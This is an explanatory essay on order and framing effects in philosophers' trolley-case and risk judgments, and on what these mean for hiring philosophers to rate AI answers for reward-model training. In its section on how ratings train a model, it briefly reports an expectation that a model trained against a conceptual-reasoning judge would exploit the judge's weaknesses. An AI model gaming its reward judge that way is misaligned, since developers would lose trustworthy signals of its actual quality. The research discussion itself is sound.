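# Order and framing effects in professional philosophers' judgments, and what they mean for using philosophers to rate AI answers

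## What is asked of a philosopher who rates AI answers

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. When the answers concern ethics, free will or consciousness, the rater may be a philosopher. Suppose a user asks a model for the best objection to utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is whichever one does the most good overall. The model writes two essays. The first essay's objection is that utilitarianism would have us kill an innocent bystander whenever the death saves several other people, which seems wrong. The second's is that the theory breaks down when amounts of good are infinite. If the universe already holds infinite happiness, adding a little more leaves the total unchanged, so a utilitarian can no longer rank a kind act above a cruel one. The philosopher has to decide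 which essay is better.

A philosopher who rates AI answers cannot look up whether utilitarianism is true. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question conceptual if nobody has realistic access to the right answer or to a widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by weighing arguments. Most philosophical questions fit this definition. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers, does not, because mathematicians agree that a proof would settle it. Whether a given chemical causes cancer is not a conceptual question either, because experiments can provide evidence. Many subjects include both conceptual and non-conceptual questions. For example, whether a certain set of rules for a voting system is self-contradictory is a mathematical question, while which properties a voting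 system ought to have is a conceptual one. From here on, "conceptual reasoning" means reasoning about questions where we have only arguments to go on.

### How a rating trains a model

When a model writes computer code, developers can run tests to check whether the code works and train the model on the results. No such test exists for an essay on utilitarianism, so developers use a person's approval instead. In approval-based training, they train a model to produce answers that human raters score highly.

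In the usual process, the model writes two or more answers to the same question, and a rater picks the best one or scores each. Once the developers have many judgments, they train another model, the reward model, to predict how a rater would score new answers. The reward model then scores far more of the original model's answers than any person could read, and the developers adjust the original model to make the kinds of answer that score well more likely. A philosopher's choice between two essays on utilitarianism can therefore affect what a model later writes about abortion or animal minds. Her mistakes can also affect later answers if they are regular enough for the reward model to learn them.

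For conceptual questions, this work is at an early stage. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes training a model on expert ratings that Cooper and colleagues collected, to predict how an expert would rate a criticism of an argument. The write-up presents this judge as a step towards a reward model, but leaves training another model against the judge's scores for later. A model trained this way would probably exploit weaknesses in the judge, according to the write-up. Developers can already use expert ratings to test models, however. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, lists a benchmark that scores models by how closely their assessments of arguments agree with the experts'. An expert rater is a person with training in a field who scores or compares AI answers so that developers can test or train a model on the scores.

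### Trolley cases and irrelevant factors

Much of the experimental evidence on philosophers' judgment comes from a different exercise, in which philosophers give a moral verdict on a short imaginary case. The three cases that matter most here descend from the "trolley problem", which the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous, and in each of them one person dies so that five live. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* uses versions in which a runaway boxcar is heading for five people. In Switch, someone flips a switch that diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In Push, someone shoves a hiker wearing a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. In Drop, someone pulls a lever that opens a trapdoor and drops one person into the boxcar's path.

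Many people judge Push worse than Switch, although the same number of people die in each. The best-known principle that would justify the difference is the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. One test is whether the plan would still work if the victim were absent. Switch would work just as well with an empty sidetrack, so the death there is a side effect. In Push, nothing would stop the boxcar without the hiker, so her death is the means of saving the five. Drop is like Push under the doctrine, because the victim's body stops the boxcar there too. The two cases differ in physical contact, which is irrelevant under the doctrine, so a philosopher who condemns Push and accepts Drop needs some other reason for judging them differently.

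Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, state the doctrine in terms of permission, as the principle that one may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing some good when one may not cause it as a means to that good. This version is more demanding, since a person could think Push worse than Switch and still think both permissible. They add that a main line of support for the doctrine is its fit with people's usual responses to cases like these.

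Philosophers care about verdicts on runaway vehicles because they use them as evidence. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, give the example of a surgeon who could save five patients by killing one healthy young person and sharing out the organs. Most people judge that the surgeon should not do it, and philosophers cite this judgment against some versions of utilitarianism. The argument relies on the judgment, which is poor evidence if it depends on something irrelevant to whether the surgeon would be acting wrongly.

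The experiments mainly concern order effects and framing effects. An order effect is a change in the verdict on a case caused by which other case the participant read before it. For example, people might judge Switch more harshly after reading Push than when they read Switch first, even though the boxcar, the switch and the person on the sidetrack are the same. A framing effect is a change in verdict caused by describing the same facts in different words. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, describe a case in which a man called Carl can make noises that draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Every participant reads the same story. Some then rate the claim that Carl should make the noises, which will result in the five being saved, and others rate the claim that he should make the noises, which will result in the fisherman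 being killed.

Calling a factor irrelevant is itself a philosophical claim, though usually a safe one. Tobia and colleagues count a factor as irrelevant when it has no bearing on whether the verdict is true. Schwitzgebel and Cushman use a test that does not require moral truths. They look for influences that they assume philosophers would not, on reflection, endorse as legitimate. Order of presentation fairly clearly counts as irrelevant on either test, but wording can be harder to classify. When Horvath and Wiegmann described the shark case on a philosophy blog, one reader suggested that "killed" might hint at an intention to kill, and that people who responded to the hint might be picking up on something morally important. Horvath answered that nothing in the story gives Carl such an intention, so anyone who inferred one would be misreading it. His answer seems right, but he had to argue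 from the details of the case to reach it.

### The expertise defence

Experimental philosophy, which uses surveys and experiments to study philosophical questions, took off in the early 2000s, and its practitioners soon reported that people's judgments about philosophical cases varied with factors of this kind. According to Horvath and Wiegmann, nearly all the participants until the early 2010s were laypeople, mostly university undergraduates. Philosophers could therefore reply that biases found in laypeople's judgments about these cases do not carry over to trained philosophers, a claim known as the expertise defence. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, calls it the most popular defence of the traditional method, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman name Kirk Ludwig, Thomas Grundmann and Timothy Williamson among the philosophers who were optimistic about expertise.

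Ludwig (2007) gives the argument in detail in *The Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, where he responds to surveys about what proper names refer to. He begins by denying that every survey response is an intuition. In his usage, an intuition comes purely from a person's grasp of the concept in question, whereas a survey response may come from a misread question, a skimmed detail, a guess about what the questioner wants, or a mistake. Many people think that a fair coin is more likely to land tails after a run of heads, but that is no reason to revise probability theory.

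Ludwig then imagined asking passers-by in a New York park which of two endless series has more members: 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, or 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. He guessed that most would choose the first. The series are equal in size, because one can pair off their members with none left over. Ludwig held that mathematical training makes people better at applying the concept of number they already have, rather than giving them a new one, and he expected the same of philosophical training. He thought difficult cases call for a discipline that teaches people to conduct thought experiments, and that philosophy is such a discipline. He did not claim that philosophers are always right, and he thought surveys of laypeople were a useful check on philosophers who let a favourite theory dictate their responses.

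The argument depends heavily on the comparison with mathematics, which is weakest for moral cases. A person who got the series wrong will often see her mistake when shown the pairing, but no one can give an equivalent demonstration for Push. Tobia and colleagues point out that there is no generally accepted method for checking whether a moral claim is true, and that most of the methods philosophers favor rely on moral intuitions themselves. Ethics students mostly learn who disagrees with them, without the repeated correction that mathematics students get. Ludwig could still be right that training teaches people to set irrelevant details aside, even where nobody can check the final verdict, but that claim needs separate evidence.

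Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010) argued in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?* that the defence includes an empirical claim, that philosophical training gives enough protection against the mistakes laypeople make. There was little evidence either way at the time. Egler and Ross divide the claim into two conditions. Training must improve performance at some task, and the improvement must protect philosophers from the distorting factors that the critics have identified. A philosopher could easily meet only the first condition, for instance by becoming very good at reading difficult texts while remaining as sensitive as anyone to the order in which two trolley cases are presented. Nado observes in *Philosophical expertise* that much of the debate was over which side had to produce the evidence. Researchers then began testing philosophers directly and found that philosophers' verdicts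 shifted too.

### Verdicts, principles and arguments

Whatever those experiments show about the expertise defence, they bear on AI training only indirectly, because a philosopher can do at least three different things with a moral question:

- She can give a verdict on a case, by saying how good or bad it is to push the hiker.
- She can endorse or reject a principle. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked their participants whether using one person's death as a means of saving others is morally better than, worse than or the same as killing one person as a side effect of saving others.
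- She can grade an argument, by saying how well a piece of reasoning supports its conclusion or how much damage an objection does to its target.

Most of the experiments test verdicts on cases, and a few also ask about principles. An expert rater has to grade arguments.

In Cooper and colleagues' dataset, raters read a short text that defends a position, then a critique of it, and score the critique on several scales. These cover how central the attacked point is to the position, how successful the attack is, whether the critique's claims are correct, how clear it is and how much of it is padding. The raters also give an overall score. One item shows how different this is from agreeing or disagreeing with a conclusion. Its text is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's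 beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the argument fails because the premise about Bertie and Madeline already contains an "ought". According to another, it fails because the premise that all her beliefs are true is itself a moral claim, since it implies that whenever she thinks someone ought to do something, he ought to do it. Both critiques reject the argument, but the raters gave the second close to full marks and the first almost nothing, because the premise the first one objects to only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, which is an ordinary fact about her.

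The philosopher's task is similar for the two essays on utilitarianism. She can ask whether each objection applies to the version of the theory under discussion without deciding whether the theory is true. The infinity objection, for example, has almost no force against someone who defended utilitarianism only for finite cases. She may also find the bystander objection more central but the infinity objection harder to answer where it applies.

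Cooper and colleagues hold that people disagree less when grading arguments than when settling conclusions, especially when they see the surrounding debate. They concede that this is hard to justify in theory, so they appeal to experience. Few large philosophical disputes have ended, yet both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This evidence is reasonable but somewhat indirect, because a rater has to judge whether an argument works, and two philosophers who agree that it is important may disagree completely about that.

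A rater also cannot always keep her own verdicts out of her grading. The bystander objection has force only for a reader who finds the killing wrong, and Cooper and colleagues accept that the objection will always rest on an appeal to intuition. If reading order affects the philosopher's verdict on Push, it may also affect her score for an essay built on Push. The infinity objection leaves much less room for that kind of error, because its main steps are closer to mathematics. How much we can learn about a rater from the trolley experiments therefore depends on what she is rating.

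Grading may also involve skills that the trolley experiments don't test. Egler and Ross report that Weinberg and colleagues distinguished critically assessing arguments from conducting thought experiments, and doubted that skill at the former would protect anyone's verdicts from bias. That doubt is serious for the expertise defence, but it matters less to someone hiring raters, who wants skill at assessing arguments for its own sake. Egler and Ross also read Williamson as placing philosophers' expertise in how they evaluate and use thought experiments, which is closer to a rater's work than having better immediate reactions would be.

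Grading, however, also exposes philosophers to persuasive writing. A trolley case is a few plain sentences, but a language model's essay argues fluently for a conclusion, and fluent prose can convince a reader without containing a sound argument, that is, one whose premises are true and support its conclusion. A philosopher whose trolley verdicts never change might still give high marks to an elegant essay with a false premise that a colleague whose verdicts shift with every reordering might notice.

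## Order and wording experiments by Schwitzgebel and Cushman

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman published two experiments on professional philosophers, in 2012 and 2015. In both, they gave philosophers and non-philosophers pairs of moral cases in different orders and compared the two groups' answers.

### The 2012 study

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers, academics from other fields, and people outside universities. They used three kinds of pairs of cases. Double-effect pairs set a case like Push beside a case like Switch. Moral-luck pairs describe people who behave identically but with different results, such as a drunk driver who harms nobody and another who kills someone. Action-omission pairs contrast doing harm with letting it happen, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning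 person and failing to offer him your own. Some participants read a pair in one order and the rest in the other.

All three groups showed order effects of similar size. One measure is the share of participants who gave both cases of a pair the same score (an equivalence rating) on a seven-point scale from "extremely morally good" to "extremely morally bad". Among philosophers, 54% rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, and 73% did when Push came first. The figures were 55% and 71% for other academics, and 53% and 68% for people outside universities. The share was therefore higher when Push came first by 19 percentage points for philosophers, 16 for other academics and 15 for people outside universities. Among philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics, it was 25 points higher (75% versus 50%), but there were only 91 people in this group.

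Most of the change between the two orders is in the ratings of Switch. Schwitzgebel (2012) gives a simplified explanation in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*. People who read Push first call pushing bad, then call flipping the switch similarly bad. People who read Switch first call flipping the switch acceptable but still call pushing bad, so they rate the two cases differently.

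At the end of the questionnaire, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the Doctrine of the Double Effect directly, and they counted anyone who called killing as a means "worse" as endorsing it. Of the philosophers who had read Switch first, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. If order made no difference, a gap at least that wide would appear in about one study in fifty. Both groups had read all the cases by then, so they differed only in the order they had read them.

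The gap was wider when the order of the moral-luck pair encouraged the same kind of scoring as the order of the other pair. Of the philosophers who saw both pairs in the order that encourages different scores for the two cases, 70% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% of those who saw both in the order that encourages equal scores. Among those with a PhD and a specialization or competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

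The result about a principle is more relevant to expert rating than the results about verdicts, since grading an essay often means deciding whether a general principle in it is plausible. Most moral philosophers have met the doctrine many times, yet reading a few short scenarios in a different order seemed to reduce support for it from a majority to a minority.

But there are two reasons to be careful with the larger gap. First, Schwitzgebel and Cushman later listed the influence of the moral-luck cases on the doctrine among the effects they had not predicted, and a pattern that researchers notice only after looking through their data is more likely to be a coincidence than one they set out to test. Second, the results for other principles were mixed. Order affected philosophers' endorsement of a principle about moral luck but not of one about actions and omissions, while the reverse was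 true for non-philosophers.

Schwitzgebel suggested, based on the 2012 results, that some philosophers reached their verdicts under the influence of order and then endorsed whichever principle would justify them, so that their skill lay in rationalizing verdicts they shared with everyone else. Jeremy Pierce, a reader who thinks ethics should start from judgments about particular cases, objected that looking for the principle behind one's verdicts is the right way to do moral theory. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle found in this way may be true, and the philosopher may even defend it well, but if her endorsement changes with the order of the cases, her verdicts cannot come from a consistent commitment to the principle. He seems right on this point. Pierce's method is only as good as the verdicts it starts from, and some of these verdicts had changed for no good reason.

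It is less clear how much this affects philosophers' considered views. Schwitzgebel and Cushman took a preliminary look at whether authors of published papers on the trolley problem who present the cases in a certain order tend to reach a certain view, and noticed no strong relationship. Philosophers have far longer to think when writing a paper than when filling in a questionnaire, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman next explored this difference, among others.

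### How the 2015 study worked

In the second study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman repeated the trolley experiment under conditions that should have helped philosophers resist order effects. They looked separately at philosophers who claimed expertise on these cases and at those who said they already had a stable opinion. They also encouraged half the participants to reflect and added pairs of cases that differed mainly in wording.

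They recruited by email from philosophy departments and comparison departments in the United States, leaving out departments they had contacted for the first study. The sample included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Most people in both groups had PhDs, including 94% of the philosophers, and 104 of the philosophers were professors who specialized in ethics. Comparing philosophers with similarly educated people makes sense because the expertise defence concerns what philosophical training adds. If philosophers had outperformed undergraduates, the cause might have been their additional years of education.

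Every participant read Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, and scored each on the same seven-point scale, where higher scores are morally worse and 4 is neutral. They then read two cases that tested the effect of wording, answered two questions about moral principles, and reported how familiar they were with the material. Schwitzgebel and Cushman deliberately chose famous cases. A philosopher who recognizes a trolley case can guess that another is coming, and so has an excellent chance of working out a consistent position before giving a score.

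Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants in the reflection condition to consider arguments for and against their initial reaction, and to think about how they would respond to other versions of the case or other ways of describing it. After reading each case, these participants had to wait 15 seconds before the question appeared, and could then take as long as they liked. They took about twice as long as participants in the control condition, who received no such instructions. The median time for the first trolley case was 98 seconds in the reflection condition and 49 seconds in the control condition.

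### Order effects in the trolley cases

Participants gave Switch an average score of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed Push or Drop, which moved it from the good side of neutral to the bad side. The scores for the other two cases moved less, and in the opposite direction. Push fell from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second, and Drop fell from 4.8 to 4.3. All three scores moved towards the score of the case before them.

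Because order changed the ratings of Switch most, it also affected how often participants gave Switch the same score as another case. When Switch came first, 24% of participants gave Push and Switch the same score, compared with 45% when Switch came second. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. These percentages combine philosophers and non-philosophers because Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no statistically significant difference between the groups in the size of the order effect on either average scores or the share of equal scores.

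An equivalence rating, which records whether a person gives Push and Switch the same score, is useful for the dispute about the doctrine because the doctrine implies that the two cases differ morally. The individual scores are less informative, since two people might use the scale differently, one of them reserving 7 for atrocities, without disagreeing about anything important. A person who thinks the cases differ slightly might still give them the same score because a seven-point scale is too coarse, but this would not explain why the order of the cases matters.

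### Lives saved and lives lost

The wording cases come from the "Asian disease" problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) traces the term "framing effect" to their work. In the version that Schwitzgebel and Cushman used, an unusual disease will kill 800 people if nobody acts, and the participant must choose between two programmes. Under Program A, 200 people will be saved. Under Program B, there is a one-quarter chance that all 800 will be saved and a three-quarters chance that nobody will. Both programmes save 200 people on average.

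Other participants read the same options in terms of deaths. The first option was described as 600 of the 800 people dying, instead of 200 being saved, and the gamble as a one-quarter chance that nobody would die and a three-quarters chance that all 800 would. A parallel case involved a nuclear meltdown that threatened 600 people. Each participant read one of the two stories in the "saved" wording and the other in the "die" wording. The cases test moral judgment as well as attitudes to risk, because choosing between the programmes is a decision about other people's lives.

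In the first case they read, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble under the "die" wording and 32% under the "saved" wording. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%. Wording had a very large effect on both groups, 47 percentage points for philosophers and 40 for non-philosophers. The difference between the groups was well within what chance would produce, so there is no good evidence that wording affects philosophers more, and no sign that it affects them less.

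Other kinds of expertise also seem to give little protection. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study by Reyna and colleagues in which intelligence analysts, whose job involves assessing risks, were more likely than college students to show the framing effect.

The second wording case also showed an order effect. *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, an earlier draft of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's paper, gives the figures for all participants together. In the second case, 60% chose the gamble under the "die" wording and 56% under the "saved" wording, so the difference between wordings had almost disappeared. The published paper suggests that the first case acted as an anchor, which is more likely than that people noticed the trick and corrected for it. Someone who has just gambled with the victims of a disease has a reason to gamble with the victims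 of a meltdown, whatever the wording, because she wants to be consistent. If so, the first wording still affected her second answer, but comparing the two wordings in the second case would no longer reveal it.

Consistency is normally a virtue in a philosopher, but it doesn't help much when the starting point is arbitrary. In the trolley cases too, someone who has condemned Push may feel obliged to condemn Switch to be consistent.

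### Reflection, familiarity and specialization

Reflection changed participants' answers. In the reflection condition, 39% of participants gave their two trolley cases the same score, compared with 54% in the control condition. Those who reflected also judged Push and Drop somewhat more harshly. However, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no evidence that reflection reduced the effects of order or wording.

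This result is disappointing because the instructions were close to the advice you would naturally give a rater: slow down, consider both sides, and ask whether you would say the same thing if the case were described differently. Still, a minute or two with an online questionnaire is a weak form of reflection. Philosophers who work on a problem for months, read colleagues' replies and revise their views in response may do much better, but the study did not test that.

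Philosophers who reported familiarity with the topics, stable opinions about them or expertise in them did not show reliably smaller effects than the other philosophers, and the trend was towards larger ones. Among all the philosophers, 77% said they were familiar with both trolley problems and the Doctrine of the Double Effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion about them before the study, and 20% claimed expertise. For framing effects, the figures were 62%, 26% and 13%.

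The table below shows the percentage of philosophers in three groups who gave both trolley cases the same score. The last row comes from the earlier draft, and the philosophers in it are also counted in one of the rows above.

| Group | Switch first | Switch second | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors specializing in ethics (99 people) | 26% | 56% | 30 points |
| All other philosophers (376 people) | 42% | 52% | 10 points |
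| Philosophers claiming both expertise and a stable opinion (73 people) | 35% | 49% | 14 points |

The ethics specialists shifted three times as far as the other philosophers, but this doesn't establish that specializing in ethics makes people more suggestible. Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared eleven pairs of subgroups, so at least one was likely to show a large difference by chance. Even taken alone, this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers advise caution about all these results, and the group of 73 is too small to show much. Among philosophers who claimed both expertise and a stable opinion about framing effects, the wording of the first case still made a difference of 44 percentage points, compared with 50 for the rest, but this comparison involves only 47 people.

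The more modest conclusion is that we cannot identify philosophers who resist order and wording effects by asking them about themselves. In these experiments, a developer would not have found raters with steadier moral verdicts by hiring ethicists or by asking candidates whether their views on a topic were settled.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their results. They still expected that people with enough expertise would not be affected much, and they doubted that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who has written some of the best-known papers on trolley cases, would treat Push and Switch alike in one order and differently in the other. They may be right, but a developer who needs hundreds of ratings cannot rely on the few philosophers who have published extensively on the exact question.

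### What changed philosophers' principles

The order effect found in 2012 on endorsement of the Doctrine of the Double Effect did not recur in 2015. In the 2015 study, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when Switch came first and 62% when Push or Drop came first, a small difference in the opposite direction. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data, ran from 12 points in this new direction to 6 points in the original one. The 16-point gap from 2012 is well outside that range.

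In 2015, unlike in the original study, the wording cases came between the trolley cases and the question about the doctrine, half the participants were in the reflection condition, and half had read Drop instead of Push. Schwitzgebel and Cushman therefore looked at the 66 philosophers who had read Push, were in the control condition, and didn't know about earlier research on philosophers and trolley problems, because their situation was closest to the original one. Of these, 22 of the 40 who had read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, as did 14 of the 26 who had read Push first. The percentages are almost identical, but with so few people the result is compatible with a gap as large as the original one.

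So the original effect might still exist under the original conditions, but it is clearly not a general feature of how philosophers treat the doctrine. The evidence that order changes their principles is also much weaker than the evidence that it changes their verdicts. The 2015 study had no moral-luck cases, so it did not retest the shift from 70% to 28%. Non-philosophers endorsed the doctrine more often when Push or Drop came first, by 58% to 51%, which is the opposite of what Schwitzgebel and Cushman had predicted.

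The philosophers' answers about general principles did depend on another factor that should be irrelevant: which of two well-known cases, Push or Drop, they had just read. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked about what they called the Personal Principle, which is about whether helping several people by harming one person face to face is better than, worse than or the same as doing so in a less personal way. Among philosophers who had read Drop, 32% said the personal way was better and 10% said it was worse. Among those who had read Push, 22% said it was better and 16% said it was worse.

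Non-philosophers moved in the same direction, but only from 30% to 25%, which was not statistically significant. Schwitzgebel and Cushman think this fits their earlier finding that philosophers are more likely than other people to adjust their principles to match verdicts the experimenters have influenced. But the evidence for a difference between the groups is weak, because a 10-point shift among philosophers and a 5-point shift among non-philosophers could easily differ by chance.

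Reading Push instead of Drop also seemed to affect support for the Doctrine of the Double Effect, although the doctrine treats the two cases alike. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had predicted that people who read Push would endorse the doctrine more often, because the physical shove makes Push seem much worse than Switch and people may use the doctrine to explain that difference. Among non-philosophers, 60% endorsed the doctrine after reading Push and 50% after reading Drop. Among philosophers, 63% and 57% did, a difference that could be due to chance.

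Participants gave Push an average score of 5.3 and Drop 4.5, so they judged the shove considerably worse than the trapdoor. Yet when asked directly about the Personal Principle, no more than 16% of any group said that harming someone in a personal way is worse, and most said it makes no difference. If physical contact explains why Push scored worse, it influenced many people who would deny that it matters.

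### How large an advantage the study could have missed

Schwitzgebel and Cushman conclude that philosophers showed order and framing effects about as large as those of similarly educated non-philosophers. They base this on finding no statistically significant difference, which is good evidence only if the study would probably have detected a difference large enough to matter. They report that their analysis of the equivalence ratings had a 95% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.23. This test is less sensitive than it sounds because of how they coded the data.

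The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. When Switch came first, 24% of participants gave Push and Switch the same score, so the odds were 24/76, or about 0.32. When Push came first, 45% did, so the odds were 45/55, or about 0.82. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.39. A ratio of 1 would mean that order made no difference, and a ratio further from 1 means a larger order effect.

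To compare philosophers with others, Schwitzgebel and Cushman used a model that predicts the logarithm of these odds. Leaving out the factors that don't matter here, it is:

log odds = *a* + *bP* + *cS* + *dPS*

*P* is +1 for philosophers and −1 for everyone else, and *S* is +1 when Switch came first and −1 when it came second. The last term, the interaction, allows order to affect the two groups differently. Moving *S* from −1 to +1 changes the log odds by 2*c* + 2*d* for a philosopher and by 2*c* − 2*d* for a non-philosopher, so the two order effects differ by 4*d*.

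The interaction odds ratio in the paper is *e* to the power *d*, and its fourth power is the ratio of the two groups' order odds ratios. The fourth power of 1.23 is about 2.3, so the study had a 95% chance of detecting a difference only if one group's order odds ratio was about 2.3 times the other's.

Other numbers in the paper are consistent with this derivation. By the same reasoning, the overall effect of order should be the square of the model's odds ratio for order. That ratio is 0.63, and its square is about 0.40, close to the raw odds ratios of 0.39 for Push and 0.37 for Drop. The order odds ratio was 0.27 for ethics specialists and 0.67 for the other philosophers, about 2.5 times as large. The paper gives the interaction as 1.3, and an unrounded value of 1.26 would produce this factor.

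Suppose that 35% of each group give the two cases the same score when Switch comes first, which is about the average in the study. If the overall order effect is as large as the one observed, a difference of a factor of 2.3 means that this share rises to 47% among philosophers (12 points) and 67% among non-philosophers (32 points) when Switch comes second. The study was very likely to detect an advantage that large for philosophers. If philosophers shifted by 18 points and non-philosophers by 27, the advantage would still be worthwhile, but the study would have missed it more often than not.

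Schwitzgebel and Cushman report a non-significant trend towards such an advantage, with smaller order effects in philosophers (interaction 1.1, confidence interval 0.99 to 1.3). Raised to the fourth power, the estimate is about 1.5 and the interval runs from just under 1 to about 2.9. These figures are approximate because raising them to the fourth power magnifies small rounding errors. The interval includes both no advantage for philosophers and a very large one.

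Combining the ethics specialists with the other philosophers gives an estimated shift of about 14 percentage points for philosophers as a whole. The shift for all participants was 21 points with Push and 24 with Drop, which implies a shift of roughly 27 points for non-philosophers. This calculation uses rounded percentages and assumes that about half of each group read each order, but 14 and 27 are still hard to describe as "about the same size". The gap may well be due to chance, especially as the 2012 study showed a slight difference in the other direction, but the 2015 results don't show that the two groups are equally affected.

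The average scores do little to settle the matter. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had a 95% chance of detecting a difference between the groups that was "small" by the usual statistical convention, but the order effect for Push was less than half that size. Even if philosophers were completely immune to order when judging Push, the study might not have detected it. The test of whether reflection helped philosophers in particular was weaker still. It involves three factors instead of two, so the relevant power is the eighth rather than the fourth, and the 95% chance applies only to differences of a factor of about 5.

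The wording results are compatible with at most a much smaller advantage for philosophers. The interaction was also 1.1, but here a value above 1 means that philosophers showed a larger framing effect. The interval ran from 0.93 to 1.2, and its lower end corresponds to a factor of about 0.75. The odds ratio for non-philosophers was 6.4, so the most favourable value for philosophers is about 4.8, which is still a very large framing effect. Later studies of other biases found a small advantage for experts, and an advantage of that size in the trolley cases would be compatible with everything Schwitzgebel and Cushman observed.

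## Experiments with other irrelevant factors

The best evidence that ethicists have a small advantage over laypeople comes from Horvath and Wiegmann, who tested five biases on the same participants. Other researchers have varied which options a dilemma offers, who has to act in it, and how the questionnaire smells. A few have compared philosophers with laypeople on questions outside ethics. These results are less consistent than those for order and wording, and some of the experiments included too few philosophers to support firm conclusions.

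### Five biases in one experiment

Horvath and Wiegmann ran their experiment online and preregistered their plan before collecting data. To count as an expert, a participant needed a master's degree or PhD in philosophy, with ethics as a specialization or an area of competence. The researchers then recruited an equal number of laypeople.

Everyone read five moral scenarios and rated how much they agreed with a claim about each. A random draw decided whether a participant saw wording that the researchers expected to increase agreement in all five scenarios, or wording that they expected to decrease it. The scenarios always came in this order:

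- Focus is the story of Carl and the shark, in which the claim mentions either the five swimmers' survival or the fisherman's death.
- Prospect uses the framing from the disease problem.
- Accounting adapts an effect called mental accounting, in which people treat equal losses differently depending on the mental budget they assign them to. In the usual example, someone who loses a ten-dollar note on the way to the theatre will still pay ten dollars for a ticket, but someone who loses a ten-dollar ticket is less likely to buy another.
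- Perspective tests for actor-observer bias, a difference between how people judge an act when they imagine doing it and when someone else does it. As in Focus, the person in the story can redirect a threat.
- Decoy adapts the decoy effect, in which a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one look more attractive. One of the options resembles Push, and the researchers put this scenario last to limit order effects.

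Across the five scenarios combined, the wording significantly affected both groups' judgments. The effect was larger among laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. Horvath and Wiegmann remark that the two groups' judgments were fairly close, without the stark differences one would expect between experts and novices in chess or mathematics.

The number of individual scenarios that count as showing a bias depends on the statistical test. Researchers usually call an effect significant if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. A two-sided test counts large differences in either direction, while a one-sided test counts only those in the direction the researchers predicted. If the result is in the predicted direction, the one-sided test gives half the probability, so a result at 8% on the two-sided test is at 4% on the one-sided test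 and counts as significant.

On the two-sided test, ethicists showed a significant bias only in Prospect, while laypeople did in both Prospect and Focus. On the one-sided test, Accounting and Decoy also became significant in both groups, raising the number of significant biases from one to three for ethicists and from two to four for laypeople. The one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction of each bias. But both added scenarios were borderline in both groups, so switching tests gives almost no evidence about whether ethicists did better.

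Only laypeople showed a significant bias in Focus, but this is also weak evidence that ethicists have an advantage, because an effect can just reach the significance threshold in one group and just miss it in the other. The groups have to be compared directly. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgements* (Wiegmann and Horvath, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports that ethicists were less biased than laypeople in Focus and Prospect, with no significant difference in the other three scenarios.

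On the philosophy blog where the researchers presented the study, Eric Schwitzgebel asked how secure these two differences were. Wiegmann gave a p-value of 0.006 for Prospect and, it seems, 0.018 for Focus. (His comment has 0.18, but a value that high would not have been significant.) The simplest correction for testing five scenarios is to multiply each p-value by five, which gives 0.03 for Prospect, still significant, and 0.09 for Focus, no longer significant. Wiegmann accepted that one might be sceptical about Focus but said he would bet on a successful replication. He added that he had also expected philosophers to resist the Prospect wording, until he learned of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results.

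The researchers also tested whether the ethicists' advantage varied across scenarios, and the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.064). So the data don't clearly show that ethicists resist only two of these five biases. Ethicists may have a small advantage in all five.

The advantage in Prospect also conflicts with the earlier finding that "saved" and "die" wordings affected philosophers about as much as other people. Schwitzgebel wondered whether this was sampling error or came from a difference in the scenarios, the participants or what they had read beforehand. What they had read could well matter, because everyone in the newer experiment read Focus just before Prospect, with the wording slanted the same way in both. If the talk of saving or killing in the shark case influenced laypeople's later answers more than ethicists', it would explain part of the gap in Prospect. We can't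 tell whether this happened, because the order of the scenarios was fixed.

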